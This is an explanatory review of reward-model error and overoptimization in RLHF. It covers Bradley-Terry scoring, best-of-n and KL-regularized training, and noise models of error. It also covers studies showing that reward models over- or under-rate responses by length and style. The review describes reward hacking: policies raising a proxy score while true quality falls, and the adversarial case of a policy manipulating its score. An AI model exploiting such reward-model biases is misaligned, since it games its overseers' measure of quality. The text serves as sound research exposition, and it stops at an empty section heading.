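# Reward model errors that follow length, style and formatting, and what they mean for models of overoptimization

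## What a reward model's error is, and three things "independent noise" can mean

A reward model is trained on human or AI preferences to give a single score to a language model's response to a prompt. Developers use one because people cannot read and judge every response that a training run produces. A training procedure, or a selection step at the time of use, then makes high-scoring responses more frequent. This improves quality to the extent that the score tracks it. Sometimes quality falls while the score keeps rising, which researchers call overoptimization.

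How far optimization can go before that happens depends on the kind of mistake the reward model makes. Simple theories treat the mistakes as noise, unrelated to how good a response is. Critics of those theories point out that the mistakes often follow visible features of the text, such as length, bullet points, hedging or a confident tone. Whether these two descriptions conflict depends on what "noise" means, and to settle that we first need to define what a score is and what its error is measured against.

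### Scores from comparisons

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, set out the usual recipe for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers first fine-tune a language model on good demonstrations. They sample two responses to the same prompt and ask a labeller which is better. Then they fit the reward model, usually a copy of the fine-tuned language model with an extra layer that outputs one number, to many such choices. The fit assumes the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of choice from 1952. For a prompt x and responses y₁ and y₂ with rewards r(x, y₁) and r(x, y₂), it gives

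P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = exp(r(x, y₁)) / [exp(r(x, y₁)) + exp(r(x, y₂))] = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)),

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Equal rewards mean an even chance, a gap of one point means 73%, and a gap of two means 88%. Training minimises the average of −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)), with y_w the response the labeller chose and y_l the one the labeller turned down.

That formula uses only the difference between the scores of two responses to the same prompt. Adding 5 to every score for one prompt and subtracting 3 from every score for another therefore changes neither the predicted choices nor the loss, and collecting more such comparisons does not determine these offsets. *ResponseRank* (2025) points out that comparisons determine rewards only up to a constant, and only among items that other comparisons connect. For example, a dataset that compares poems only with poems does not determine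 how poems score relative to everything else.

The missing constant is harmless when choosing among answers to one prompt, but it matters when filtering a dataset that spans many prompts. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) measured this effect in *Poolwise*. They took six open reward models, subtracted from each score the average score of separate reference responses to the same prompt, and kept the top 30% of the whole pool. The subtraction could not change the ranking within any prompt, but it lowered the mean helpfulness of the selected set for all six models, by 0.07 to 0.33 points on a scale from 0 to 4. For the three models trained on pairwise preferences, the drop was between 0.15 and 0.33. So the level of a prompt's scores carried information about quality in these models, even though the Bradley-Terry loss does not determine that level.

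With that in place, the error has a simple definition. Call the true reward V: how good a response really is by the standard the reward model is meant to capture. Call the proxy score U. The error X is the difference, so that

U = V + X,

which is the decomposition that Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, use. Any constant added to a prompt's scores goes straight into X, so the absolute size of an error means nothing. What has meaning is how far the reward model overrates one response relative to the others for the same prompt. Units need settling as well, since V and U must share a scale before anyone can subtract them. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, therefore shift each reward model so that the unoptimized policy averages zero, and rescale the scores before comparing them.

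### Two ways to optimize a score

The simpler method is best-of-n: sample n responses from the base policy (the language model before any optimization against the reward model) and keep the one with the highest score. To express how far this moves the output, researchers use KL divergence, the average over the new distribution of log(new probability / old probability), in nats. The standard formula for best-of-n is

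KL = log n − (n − 1)/n.

The KL divergence of best-of-n sampling from the base policy is log n − (n − 1)/n. Let u be the winner's position in the base policy's distribution of scores, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. Since u is uniform for a single random draw and has density n·u^(n−1) for the best of n, the KL divergence is the average of log(n·u^(n−1)) over best-of-n samples. This equals log n plus (n − 1) times the average of log u, and the average of log u is −1/n. The divergence grows slowly with n, from 1.8 nats at n = 16 to 5.9 at n = 1,000 and about 10 at n = 60,000, the largest n that Gao and colleagues tried.

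The formula is only an upper bound on the divergence. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) disproves the equality that earlier work had assumed, and *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) derives the bound by a different route. In the first paper's counterexample, a model can answer only 0 or 1, with equal probability, and the reward favours 1. The true divergence never exceeds log 2, about 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit as n increases. The calculation above fails in this case because the n samples repeat. The formula is close to exact when every response is individually improbable and n is small enough that repeats are rare. Long free-form answers usually meet these conditions, unlike yes-or-no answers.

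The other method trains the language model itself. KL-regularized training looks for the policy that maximizes the average of U minus β times the KL divergence from the base policy, where β sets the price of moving away. The optimum has a closed form:

optimized probability of y ∝ base probability of y × exp(U(x, y)/β).

A constant added to all of a prompt's scores cancels when the probabilities are normalized, so here too only differences within a prompt count. The scale of the scores still matters, because doubling every score has the same effect as halving β. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) note in *Reward Bias Substitution* that two reward models that rank every pair alike can therefore still produce different policies. Substituting V + X for U splits the weight into exp(V/β) × exp(X/β), so a point of error raises a response's probability exactly as much as a point of quality. Error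 and quality also count equally in best-of-n, which selects on U alone.

KL divergence is a poor measure for comparing reinforcement learning with best-of-n. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning produced a much larger KL divergence for the same amount of optimization.

Both methods draw on the upper end of the score distribution, so it matters how quickly extreme values become rare. Kwa and colleagues call a distribution heavy-tailed if e^(tx) × P(X > x) goes to infinity as x grows, for every t > 0, which means that the chance of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any exponential. In a light-tailed distribution, such as the normal, extremes become rare at least exponentially fast. Student's t with three degrees of freedom is heavy-tailed. A draw above 10 has a probability of about one in a thousand under that t distribution and less than one in 10²³ under the standard normal.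 If the score is heavy-tailed, a policy can raise its average score by any amount with almost no increase in KL divergence, by slightly more often producing responses with extremely high scores.

A model with a finite context window has finitely many possible inputs, so its scores have a maximum and cannot be strictly heavy-tailed. Kwa and colleagues count a distribution as effectively heavy-tailed if it reaches large enough values and a heavy-tailed curve fits it well over its range.

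### What stands in for true reward

Nobody observes V, so every measurement of X compares the score with a substitute for V. Where the substitute is wrong, the measurement misattributes part of the score between V and X.

Human labels are the obvious choice for V, but Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that some of them record no preference at all. People answer questions on which they have no opinion, form a view on the spot from whatever cue stands out, or interpret "helpful" differently, with one annotator taking it to mean informative and another supportive. In two RLHF datasets, the inconsistency leaned in particular directions, so averaging more annotators would not cancel it. Removing the most inconsistent annotators flipped the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that choices between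 a clearly better and a clearly worse answer probably rest on stable preferences. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) reports that overall preference scores give too little weight to factuality and that an assertive tone distorts how people mark errors. If a researcher uses such labels as V, the annotators' bias toward assertive answers counts as quality, and a reward model that reproduces the bias has no error.

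Gao and colleagues avoided the cost of human labels with a gold reward model, a larger model whose scores they define as the truth. Theirs had 6 billion parameters, and the proxies they trained on its labels had from 3 million to 3 billion. An experimenter can query a gold model on any output at any stage of optimization, which makes it practical to measure whole curves. But the gold model always marked the response with the higher gold score as the winner, so the proxies saw no label noise, and their errors must come from limited data, limited size and the training process. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) likewise cautions that model judges are more consistent than people. Gao and colleagues add that the method leaves out any gap between the labels and what people want, and that reward models may be substantially correlated with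 one another. If the gold model and the proxy both overrate long answers, subtracting one score from the other cancels the bias they share, and the measured error looks less tied to length than it is.

A recent version of the setup has the same difficulty. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained a 32-billion-parameter gold judge on Reddit votes for short stories and used it to label data for smaller judges, which pick a winner from a pair instead of scoring each response. The gold judge agreed with 79% of held-out vote labels, but those labels were for stories written by people, not text written by a policy after optimization. The gold judge, the smaller judges and the policies also all belong to the Qwen3 family. Raychev and colleagues call the gold judge a learned anchor and do not claim that it measures writing quality independently.

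Tasks with checkable answers can be scored without relying on anyone's taste. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, for example, also tested their reward models on IFEval, a benchmark on which a program verifies whether a response followed its instructions. But such checks don't cover every task, since no program can check whether a story is good. Even where checks exist, the finding can depend on which one is used. Lamparth and colleagues trained a small Llama model against a reward with a length penalty. Its accuracy fell on TriviaQA, which asks for free-form answers, but did not change on MMLU, which is multiple-choice, so testing only on MMLU would have shown no harm.

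### Three claims in one phrase

"The error is independent noise" can mean that nothing about a response predicts its error, that the error is statistically independent of true reward, or that the error is light-tailed. People conflate these meanings, but each can hold without the others.

The first meaning, unpredictability, must be that no feature one could name, such as length or the number of bullet points, predicts X. An ordinary trained reward model is a fixed function of prompt and response, so it doesn't add fresh random noise each time it scores. When Modrzejewski and Radzikowski recomputed three models' scores on a different type of GPU at a different numerical precision, the new scores correlated with the old at 0.9996 or higher. The randomness lies in which response the language model happens to write. Language models prompted to act as judges are an exception if their ratings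 are sampled, and for two such judges the same researchers averaged ten ratings per response.

A correlation between score and length is not enough to show that a reward model's error depends on length. Lamparth and colleagues define a reward model's linear reliance on a set of surface features as the coefficients of the best linear approximation to its scores over a stated collection of responses. These coefficients describe the score U, not its error. If the score rises with length because longer responses to those prompts are better, the reliance comes from true quality V and there is no error to explain.

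Noise can also be independent of true reward, which means that the error X has the same distribution at every value of true reward V. An error can be unbiased without meeting this condition. Kwa and colleagues construct one that averages zero at every value of V, but has a wide spread when V is near its mean and vanishes elsewhere. As selection favors higher and higher scores, the true reward of the selected responses returns to the average, because only responses with V near its mean have errors large enough to reach the top.

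An error can be independent even if it is perfectly predictable. The following example uses four invented responses to one prompt, all equally likely under the base policy. The reward model adds a point for every 100 words above 200 and subtracts one for every 100 below.

| Response | True reward V | Length (words) | Error X | Score U |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 100 | −1 | 1 |
| B | 2 | 300 | +1 | 3 |
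| C | 4 | 100 | −1 | 3 |
| D | 4 | 300 | +1 | 5 |

Length determines the error exactly, but knowing a response's true reward does not help predict its error, because the weak responses, A and B, have errors of −1 and +1, and so do the good ones, C and D. KL-regularized training with β = 1 would raise the average true reward from 3 to 3.76, whether the errors were set by length or by a coin toss. When length sets them, training also raises the average length from 200 words to 276, a change that a theory with only V and X does not include.

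The independence in the table depends on which responses the base policy writes. If the policy never padded a weak answer, response B would disappear. The reward model would be unchanged, but every weak response would have an error of −1, while the good ones would still have −1 or +1. An error that follows length is independent of true reward only if length is also independent of true reward among the responses a given policy writes to a given prompt, and there is no general reason to expect that. Gao and colleagues use independent noise as their simplest case, but they also use length to illustrate two other failures. In one, longer answers are better throughout the training data, and the reward model extends the rule to lengths where it no longer holds. In the other, informativeness makes answers both longer and better, so selecting for length yields more words but no more information.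 Kwa and colleagues say that independence "seems to be violated in practice".

Whether an error has light tails is a separate question from whether it is predictable or independent of V. If a developer caps the length of responses, the length error in the table has an upper limit, so it is light-tailed however predictable it is. An error drawn afresh from Student's t for every response would be unpredictable and independent of V, but heavy-tailed.

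The mathematical results assume different combinations of these properties. Gao and colleagues derive their noise formula by assuming that the error is independent of true reward, that true reward is normally distributed, and that the noise is either normal or confined to a narrow range. Kwa and colleagues need both independence and light tails to show that true reward grows without limit as the KL penalty weakens. Neither result assumes that the error is unpredictable, so a strong correlation between error and length does not by itself contradict the independence assumption. It does if length also correlates with true reward among the responses being compared.

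## The case for treating the error as independent noise

A reward model's error has many sources, including limited training data, limited model size, disagreement among annotators and randomness in training. If these sources don't push the error in a common direction, a natural first guess is that the total error is independent of how good a response is. This assumption is also convenient, because the variances of the true reward and the error are then enough to predict how much of a rise in the score is real.

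### How much of a high score is real

Suppose that true reward V and error X are independent among the base policy's responses to a prompt, and that both follow normal distributions. A response has scored u. To find the true reward to expect from it, let

k = Var(V) / (Var(V) + Var(X))

and split V into kU and a remainder, V − kU. The covariance of the remainder with the score is Cov(V, U) − k·Var(U). Independence makes Cov(V, U) equal to Var(V) and Var(U) equal to Var(V) + Var(X), so this covariance is zero. For jointly normal variables, zero covariance means independence, and the remainder therefore has the same average at every score. It follows that

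E[V | U = u] = E[V] + k·(u − E[V] − E[X]).

Under the regressional identity of Gao and colleagues, each extra point of score consists of k points of true reward and 1 − k points of error. The identity is only approximate when the error is confined to a narrow range instead of being normally distributed.

For an example, let V have variance 1 and X variance 0.5, both with mean zero. Then k = 2/3, and a response that scores 3 has an expected true reward of 2. Best-of-n sampling gives:

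| n | KL divergence bound (nats) | Expected score | Expected true reward | Expected error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.8 | 2.16 | 1.44 | 0.72 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 3.97 | 2.65 | 1.32 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 5.23 | 3.49 | 1.74 |

The reward model overrates the highest-scoring response by more as n grows, but that response's true reward also keeps rising. With an error-free score, the best of 1,000 responses would have a true reward of 3.24. The noise reduces the gain by 18% at every n.

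In KL-regularized training the cost takes another form. If V and X are independent, the factor exp(X/β) that the error contributes to a response's weight leaves the mix of true rewards unchanged, so training on the noisy score yields the same distribution of V as training on V itself at the same price β. What the noise adds is KL divergence, because the policy also moves toward responses with lucky errors. With normal distributions, average true reward rises by Var(V)/β, and the KL divergence is (Var(V) + Var(X))/(2β²). Eliminating β and writing d for √KL gives

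rise in true reward = √2 · d · Var(V) / √(Var(V) + Var(X)).

This is a straight line in d. Its slope is 1.15 in the example and would be 1.41 without noise.

### The founding experiment

Gao and colleagues published the identity together with the experiment that founded the quantitative study of overoptimization. Their main policy was a GPT-3 model with 1.2 billion parameters, fine-tuned on human demonstrations. The gold reward model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, 90,000 for training the proxies and 10,000 for checking them. Gao and colleagues then optimized against each proxy, using best-of-n and reinforcement learning without a KL penalty, and tracked the gold score. Measured from the base policy's average, it followed

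- R(d) = d(α − βd) for best-of-n,
- R(d) = d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning.

Here α and β are constants fitted separately for each method, and this β is unrelated to the coefficient on the KL penalty. Gao and colleagues found both formulas by trial and error. The second cannot hold near d = 0, where its slope is infinite. The best-of-n formula passed a stricter test. They chose it using data up to n = 1,000, and it still fitted when they later extended the experiment to n = 60,000.

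In the best-of-n formula, the αd term is the straight line that the noise model predicts. The proxy score also rises roughly in proportion to d, and Gao and colleagues attribute the gap between its slope and α to noise. The −βd² term bends the curve downward, and the noise model has no equivalent term. The gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) under best-of-n and at d = e^(α/β − 1) under reinforcement learning, then falls.

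Larger proxies gave higher peaks. For best-of-n, both constants changed smoothly with the proxy's size. For reinforcement learning, one value of α fitted every size, and only β shrank as the proxy grew. Since α is the height of that curve at d = 1, all the proxies gave about the same gold reward at a divergence of one nat, and size made a difference only at larger divergences. This fits poorly with the noise model, because a larger proxy that simply had a less noisy score should already be ahead at one nat.

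More training data also raised the gold score, provided the data were new. Four passes over the same comparisons were no better than one, but a single pass over four times as many comparisons was much better. Gao and colleagues used their formula to work out the effect of retraining the reward model during reinforcement learning. If developers train a new reward model on fresh labels at each of k equal steps, and α and β stay constant, the final gold score rises by βd log k and the α term does not change. By this formula, fresh labels reduce the downward bend in the gold score but not the loss to noise.

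### When large errors are common

The straight line depends on normal error, and the result can be very different when large errors are more common. If responses are either right (V = 1) or wrong (V = 0), in equal numbers, then a response that scores s is either right with an error of s − 1 or wrong with an error of s. The odds that it is right are therefore p(s − 1)/p(s), where p is the density of the error. The table gives the chance that it is right for three kinds of error: normal with variance 1, Laplace with scale 1 (whose tails shrink at a fixed exponential rate), and Student's t with three degrees of freedom.

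| Score | Normal error | Laplace error | Student's t error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 92% | 73% | 75% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 73% | 60% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 73% | 51% |

With normal error, an error of 10 is so much rarer than an error of 9 that a response scoring 10 is almost certainly right. With Laplace error, each extra point of error is e times rarer, so all scores above 1 are equally strong evidence that the response is right. With Student's t error, errors of 99 and 100 are almost equally likely, so a score of 100 is almost no evidence either way.

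Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, prove the general version for any bounded true reward and an error independent of it. With normally distributed error, best-of-n keeps improving toward the highest possible true reward as n grows. With Laplace error, it levels off between the average and the maximum. With heavy-tailed error, it returns to the base policy's average, so if any moderate n beats a random pick, some finite n is best.

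They checked this in simulations with n up to 512. Student's t errors with 2.5 to 6 degrees of freedom produced a decline at all six correlations they tried between score and true reward. A stronger correlation made the decline milder and moved it to larger n. With 30 degrees of freedom there was no decline up to n = 512, although the theory implies one at some larger n.

Kwa and colleagues drop the upper limit on true reward, which is why their result for light-tailed, independent error is growth without limit and not an approach to a maximum. (The theorem as worded leaves out independence, but their discussion lists it as a requirement.)

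For heavy-tailed scores, Kwa and colleagues construct policies that raise the average score with almost no KL divergence from the base policy. These policies raise the probability of scoring above a high threshold t to about 1/t. For Student's t with three degrees of freedom, this adds about 1.5 points to the average score whatever the threshold. The KL divergence is 0.08 nats for a threshold of 100 and 0.013 nats for a threshold of 1,000. The average of a light-tailed V can hardly change with so little divergence. The score can therefore climb without limit while true reward ends up no higher than the base policy's, which they call catastrophic Goodhart. They prove that such policies exist, but think it more likely that actual training with a fixed KL penalty would increase both the score and the divergence, which could leave room for true reward to grow.

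They find a similar split for a simpler procedure that keeps only responses scoring above a threshold. As the threshold rises, average true reward grows without limit if the error's tail thins faster than any exponential. It returns to the base policy's average if the error is heavy-tailed and its tail is sufficiently heavier than the true reward's.

Heavy-tailed error does no lasting harm if quality has an even heavier tail. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove this for power laws, distributions in which the chance of exceeding x falls as a power of x. Among the top-scoring options, the correlation between score and quality approaches 1 as selection tightens if quality has the heavier tail, but turns negative if the error does.

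With normal distributions, the correlation between score and true reward among the top-scoring responses also falls toward zero, though very slowly, even while average true reward keeps rising. Scores within a narrow top slice are nearly equal, so most of the differences in quality there are unrelated to score. A low correlation among the top-scoring responses is therefore no evidence that optimization has stopped working.

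### The tails of real scores

Whether the favourable results apply depends on how the errors of actual reward models are distributed. Kwa and colleagues examined the scores of two open reward models, one based on Pythia 1.4B and the other Starling 7B-alpha. The Pythia model's scores for 30,000 sequences of random tokens looked approximately normal. Starling's scores for 16,000 texts written by Llama 7B-chat also looked approximately normal, apart from a longer tail on the low side. Its scores for random tokens were ambiguous, and one plot contained an outlier that could indicate a heavy tail.

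Kwa and colleagues also searched directly for token sequences that Starling scores too highly. The best sequence they found scored 2.24, against an average of 0.33 for Llama's own output, but Llama was extremely unlikely to generate it. A policy that produced it 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 nats from Llama and gain only about 0.02 points of average score. Heavy tails are dangerous because they allow large gains in score with little divergence, and this sequence gives a small gain with a large divergence.

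These tests examine only the score U, but the theorems are about the error X. Kwa and colleagues argue that a light-tailed score strongly suggests a light-tailed error, since if X were heavy-tailed, heavy tails in V would have to cancel those in X. The argument is firmer for exactly normal scores, because Harald Cramér proved that if the sum of two independent variables is normal, both variables are normal. But this assumes that X and V are independent, and a plot can only show that scores are approximately normal.

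Best-of-n compares responses to the same prompt, so the shape of the scores within a prompt matters more than their shape across a dataset. *BEACON* (Wan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) offers some evidence on this. It presents a method for deciding when to stop sampling responses, and the method's guarantee of optimality assumes normal scores. Scores from Nvidia's Nemotron reward model, pooled across prompts, formed roughly bell-shaped curves for correct and for incorrect answers. For one prompt shown as typical, the scores were also roughly normal. For another, most scores were high and a few were very low, but such low outliers matter little to a method that picks the maximum. The evidence is limited to plots of a few examples, without a formal test. The two pooled curves also had different widths, whereas independent error would give them the same width, though differences between prompts could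 explain this.

None of these samples shows rare errors. Gui and colleagues prove that a defect confined to the top fraction δ of scores has little effect on best-of-n until n approaches 1/δ. A sample of 16,000 texts can therefore look normal and provide almost no information about errors that occur once in a million texts. Reinforcement learning can make responses with these errors common because it changes the policy itself.

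### Predictions and first tests

The noise model makes testable predictions. If both true reward and error are normal, true reward never falls as the score rises. If the error is independent, whatever its distribution, the model makes the weaker prediction that selecting by score never does worse than picking at random. This holds because the chance that an error X pushes a response's score above a given threshold t, P(X > t − v), never falls as true reward v rises, so good responses are never underrepresented among high-scoring ones.

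Experiments with ensembles, which combine the scores of several reward models, test another prediction. If the models' errors are independent of one another and equally large, averaging the scores of m models divides the error variance by m. In the example above, averaging five models would raise k from 0.67 to 0.91.

If features of the text also don't predict the error, optimization should change a feature only to the extent that it correlates with quality. For example, if bullet points are equally common in good and bad responses, selecting on the score should not change how common they are.

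In the original experiment, gold reward rose and then declined as optimization continued, contradicting the prediction that true reward never falls. Gao and colleagues note that a decline is impossible under their identity, and conclude that either the noise did not meet their assumptions or some other process was at work. They illustrate best-of-n selection with the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" and a 12-million-parameter proxy. At n = 10, the answer with the highest proxy score was "A sponge", with a gold score of 0.48. At n = 100, it was a sentence about a tornado, with a much higher proxy score but a gold score of −0.34. At n = 30,000, it was a description of a pothole, with a gold score of 0.55. The gold score varies erratically like this for single prompts, and the smooth rise and fall appears only in the average over many prompts.

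To sort the possible causes, Gao and colleagues use a taxonomy that David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant published in 2018. It divides failures of a measure under optimization, known collectively as Goodhart's law, into four kinds:

- Regressional: selecting for a high score also selects for noise.
- Extremal: optimization reaches unusual outputs, for which the score no longer tracks quality as it did in the training data.
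- Causal: the score relies on a feature that accompanies quality without producing it, so adding more of the feature does not help.
- Adversarial: the policy actively manipulates the score.

Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to extremal failure and consider their models too weak for adversarial failure. They expect causal failure to look much like regressional failure in their curves. The loss they ascribe to noise could therefore come partly from a reward model that favors length or another feature correlated with quality, and a plot of gold reward against KL divergence would not distinguish this from noise.

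Gui and colleagues' data contradict even the weaker prediction in some cases. They analysed public sets of 32 responses per prompt, generated by four language models on five tasks with checkable answers and scored by 13 reward models. In 59 of the 65 combinations of task and reward model, the top eighth of responses by score were correct at least as often as the average response. All six exceptions came from MBPP+, a set of Python programming problems. For three of those six reward models, the highest-scoring of the 32 responses was correct 8 to 17 percentage points less often than a random pick. Independent error cannot produce this result, however heavy its tails. The other combinations are consistent with independent noise on this check, which only covers n up to 32.

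Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, tested the model's numerical predictions. If true reward and error are normal and independent, k also determines the reward model's accuracy, the share of random pairs that it ranks in the right order. Wen and colleagues computed the relation numerically, but their integral has a closed form:

accuracy = 1/2 + arcsin(√k)/π.

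An accuracy of 75% corresponds to k = 0.5, which means half of any rise in the score is real. An accuracy of 90% corresponds to k = 0.90. If this relation held, developers could predict the loss from optimization just by measuring accuracy on a fixed set of pairs.

To check this prediction, Wen and colleagues trained ten reward models from the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model, flipping a different share of the training labels for each. Each model in turn served as the gold model, with the other nine as proxies. They then ran best-of-n with n up to 1,280 on 2,733 prompts. More accurate proxies generally delivered more of the achievable gain, with a rank correlation of 0.75, but some pairs of models were far from the predicted curve.

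The results also depended on the gold model. When the gold model was trained on unflipped labels, gold reward hardly fell for any proxy, as the noise model predicts. When it was trained with 15% of labels flipped, gold reward fell for nearly all proxies, and pairs with similar accuracy could differ widely in how much they overoptimized. Random label flips are about as close to pure noise as an experimenter can add to training data, yet the resulting reward models' errors did not consistently behave like independent normal noise.

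## Evidence that the error follows length

If a reward model's error is not pure noise, length is an obvious feature to check, because it is easy to count and long answers often score well. But a long answer's high score is an error only if the reward model overrates the answer. The answer may instead be better than the shorter ones, or its prompt may be one for which every answer scores highly.

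### What a correlation with length can show

The easiest measure is a pooled correlation between score and length, computed across all responses in a dataset regardless of prompt. It mixes all of these causes. Suppose a reward model gives 1.0 and 0.8 to two answers to a factual question, 50 and 100 words long, and 3.0 and 2.8 to two essays answering a second prompt, 400 and 450 words long. The correlation between length and score across the four responses is 0.97, yet for each prompt the shorter response scores higher, and best-of-n would pick it.

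The gap between the two prompts in this example affects the linear reliance that Lamparth and colleagues define, even though it does not affect an optimized policy. They therefore also derive a version that ignores constants added to a prompt's scores.

Researchers calculate a within-prompt correlation among responses to the same prompt, then average it over prompts. This removes differences between prompts, but not real differences in quality between responses. To isolate the error, an experimenter has to change a response's length while keeping its correctness fixed.

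### Correlations across and within prompts

In an early study, *Loose lips sink ships*, Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2023) trained a reward model on Anthropic's helpful and harmless dataset of human preferences. They used it to score 4,000 outputs of a fine-tuned language model, then pooled the outputs across prompts and plotted the scores against the logarithm of length. They describe the correlation as strong, and object that length alone should not determine how helpful or harmless an answer is. They suggest it may arise because annotators lean toward longer answers and because length is easier for a reward model to learn than what people intended. The plot is compatible with this explanation, but the correlation could also arise because longer outputs are better or because they answer prompts that score higher overall.

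Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, measured both pooled and within-prompt correlations for five open reward models. The oldest is a 2023 model from OpenAssistant, built on the DeBERTa language model. Three are Skywork-Reward-V2 models, which share a training pipeline but use different base models, and one is from the Allen Institute for AI (AllenAI). The pooled correlations use RewardBench2, a benchmark of preferred and rejected responses. The within-prompt correlations use 64 responses to each of 512 open-ended prompts from AlpacaEval and 807 grade-school mathematics questions from GSM8K.

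| Reward model | Pooled, RewardBench2 | Within prompt, AlpacaEval | Within prompt, GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 0.611 | 0.168 | 0.297 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 0.465 | 0.088 | −0.024 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 0.296 | 0.065 | −0.005 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 0.369 | −0.061 | 0.030 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.267 | 0.134 | 0.022 |

All five pooled correlations are clearly positive. Within prompts, most correlations are small and some are negative. The columns are not strictly comparable, because they cover different responses and the pooled figures are rank correlations. But Fein and colleagues also report a pooled figure for the AlpacaEval responses, where the average size of the correlation across the five models was 0.316 with all prompts pooled and 0.10 within prompts. So most of the apparent link between score and length came from differences between prompts.

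A correlation of 0.1 between score and length can still matter under optimization. If the two were jointly normal, picking the highest-scoring of 64 responses would raise the average length by about a quarter of a standard deviation.

Labelled pairs help separate error from quality, since both responses share a prompt and the label identifies the better one. Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026), in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, split pairs from the original RewardBench by whether the preferred response was longer or shorter than the other. The reward model FsfairX picked the preferred response in 95.1% of pairs when it was longer and in 77.9% when it was shorter. The corresponding figures were 89.9% and 89.3% for the 2-billion-parameter GRM, and 96.7% and 95.7% for the 70-billion-parameter INF.

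Difficulty alone probably does not explain FsfairX's gap of 17 points between the two groups. The groups contain different pairs, so one could be harder, but all three models judged the same pairs, and the other two did about equally well on both groups.

A reward model can perform evenly on one benchmark and still be sensitive to presentation on another. On RM-Bench, which tests sensitivity to style, GRM's accuracy was 86.7% when the better response was more stylish and 45.7% when it was less stylish. Shinoda and colleagues found similar drops for FsfairX and INF. Style in that benchmark covers more than length, so these drops cannot be attributed to length alone.

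### Changing the length of the same response

To avoid comparing unrelated responses, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, had GPT-4o rewrite each response, changing only one attribute, such as length. GPT-4o also corrected typos and altered other details, so comparing a rewrite with its original would count these changes as effects of length. They therefore had GPT-4o rewrite each rewrite to reverse the change in the attribute, and compared the two rewrites, reasoning that both contained the same unintended changes. The method gives the correct average effect if the unintended changes do not depend on the direction of the rewrite and their effect on the score simply adds to that of the chosen attribute.

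They checked the method on a sentiment classifier, for which the length of a film review should hardly matter. They selected samples of reviews in which long ones were increasingly likely to be positive. As this correlation grew, a simple comparison of long and short reviews showed a larger effect of length, but the estimate from double rewriting stayed near zero.

On several leading reward models, the simple comparison also gave much larger length effects than double rewriting did. Reber and colleagues suggest that length bias may be "mainly an artifact of bias in naive evaluations". They also compared FsfairX with a model that the company NCSOFT developed to correct several of FsfairX's biases, including length. By the double-rewrite estimate, the improvement on length was smaller than it first appeared, and the newer model may have gained a penalty on complexity.

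Their evidence gives good reason to distrust simple comparisons, but it does not establish how large the length error is. GPT-4o can hardly lengthen an answer without adding material or shorten one without removing some, so the unintended changes may well depend on whether it is lengthening or shortening. The added material may also improve the answer, in which case a higher score is not an error. An average effect near zero can also result from a preference for length on some prompts and against it on others.

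Fein and colleagues also held correctness fixed in their test. They had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct attempt each GSM8K problem 100 times, checked the answers, and sampled one incorrect and one correct response. The same model then rewrote the correct response to be at least two to three times longer, with more explanation but the same answer. The incorrect responses averaged 183.9 words, the concise correct ones 171.1, and the verbose correct ones 477.3.

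Each reward model then compared the incorrect response with each of the two correct ones. If length did not affect a model's ranking, it would rank the correct response higher equally often in both comparisons.

| Reward model | Chose concise correct over incorrect | Chose verbose correct over incorrect | Difference (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | +34.2 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | −11.8 |
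| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | −13.9 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | −25.0 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | −7.5 |

DeBERTa did no better than chance when the two responses were of similar length. It therefore chose the correct response 83.7% of the time because that response was longer, not because of any skill at mathematics. The four newer models usually identified the correct response, but less often when it was verbose. The AllenAI model's accuracy was close to chance.

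Fein and colleagues attribute the reversal to the newer models' training data, which developers had curated to remove a preference for verbose answers. They think this curation can introduce the opposite bias. The explanation is plausible, but the experiment does not test it, because it includes no version of a newer model trained without the curation.

A lower score for a verbose answer is not always an error. Someone who asks a grade-school mathematics question may reasonably prefer 170 words to 480, and the rewriting may have introduced mistakes in the added steps. Comparing the verbose answer with an incorrect one avoids most of this problem. Few people would prefer a wrong answer because the right one was wordy, so a reward model that switches to the wrong answer for that reason has made an error. However, the test measures only how these models treat padding, not how they treat answers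 that are longer because they contain more information.

The newer models' within-prompt correlations on GSM8K were close to zero, although the same models lost between 7.5 and 25 points in the controlled test. Responses sampled from a language model may vary less in length than the rewritten ones, so the penalty would hardly show in ordinary samples. Or longer samples may have been correct more often, which would offset the penalty. If the first explanation is right, checking the base policy's ordinary output could miss an error that appears once optimization changes the length of responses.

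### Errors whose size depends on length

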